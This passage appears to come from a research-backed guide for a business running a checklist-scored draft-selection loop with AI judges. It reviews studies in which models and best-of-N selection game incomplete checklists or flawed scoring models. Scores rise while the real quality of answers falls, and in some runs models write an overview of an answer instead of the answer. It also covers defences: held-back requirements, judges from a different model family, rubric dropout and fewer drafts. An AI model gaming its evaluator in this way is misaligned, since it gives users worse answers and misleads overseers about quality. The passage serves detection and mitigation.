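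The best-supported way to detect an incomplete list of requirements is to hold some back from the loop. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the score on the doctors' criteria fell by 28 points while the ordinary checklist score rose. The shop could hold back the question of whether a customer would know what the heater is for, and use it to compare first drafts with the drafts the loop returns. If the violation count falls while the answers to that question get worse, the loop is doing harm. The audit should use a judge from a different family, because a judge from the same family as the training judge detected a smaller loss.

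The audit loses its value if the developer keeps adjusting the loop until its notices meet the held-back requirements. Mandatory requirements such as the safety warning should stay in the loop, since the audit happens only after the program has returned the notice.

Separately testing whether the draft answers the request is sensible, but little direct evidence supports it. In early runs of the successful checklist training, models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The researchers then added a requirement to address the request directly, without off-topic material. All the main results include this requirement, so they don't show how much it contributed. Rewriting rarely caused this kind of failure in IBM's experiment, so the test may seldom change the outcome. If the shop uses such a test, it should be mandatory.

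In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) omitted a different random part of each checklist at every training step, so that a trick aimed at one item wouldn't always work. Omitting about half of the items raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from a stronger judge late in training by 2 points on medical questions and 7 points on scientific ones. Omitting 60% lowered the medical score slightly.

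Leaving out requirements during training slowed the decline in the scientific score but didn't stop it. The score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without omissions, and stopping the ordinary training at its peak would have given a better model than either. There's less reason to expect a benefit in a loop that chooses once among finished drafts, because the generator can't learn from that choice, so leaving out a requirement mostly throws away information.

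Generating only a few drafts makes it less likely that the chosen one scores well because of the checker's errors, and still gives much of the improvement. In the formula by Gao and colleagues, if the best number of drafts were 1,000, choosing among five would give about 60% of the maximum improvement. In tests by Gui and colleagues, choosing at random among several high-scoring drafts worked about as well as limiting their number. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried this random choice with 75 candidate actions for models that control robots and found only a modest benefit.

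Even a small number of drafts isn't safe with every checker, since three of the scoring models made the results worse with as few as two drafts. The shop could have a person label a few dozen sets of drafts and compare the checker's choices with random choices before letting it choose.
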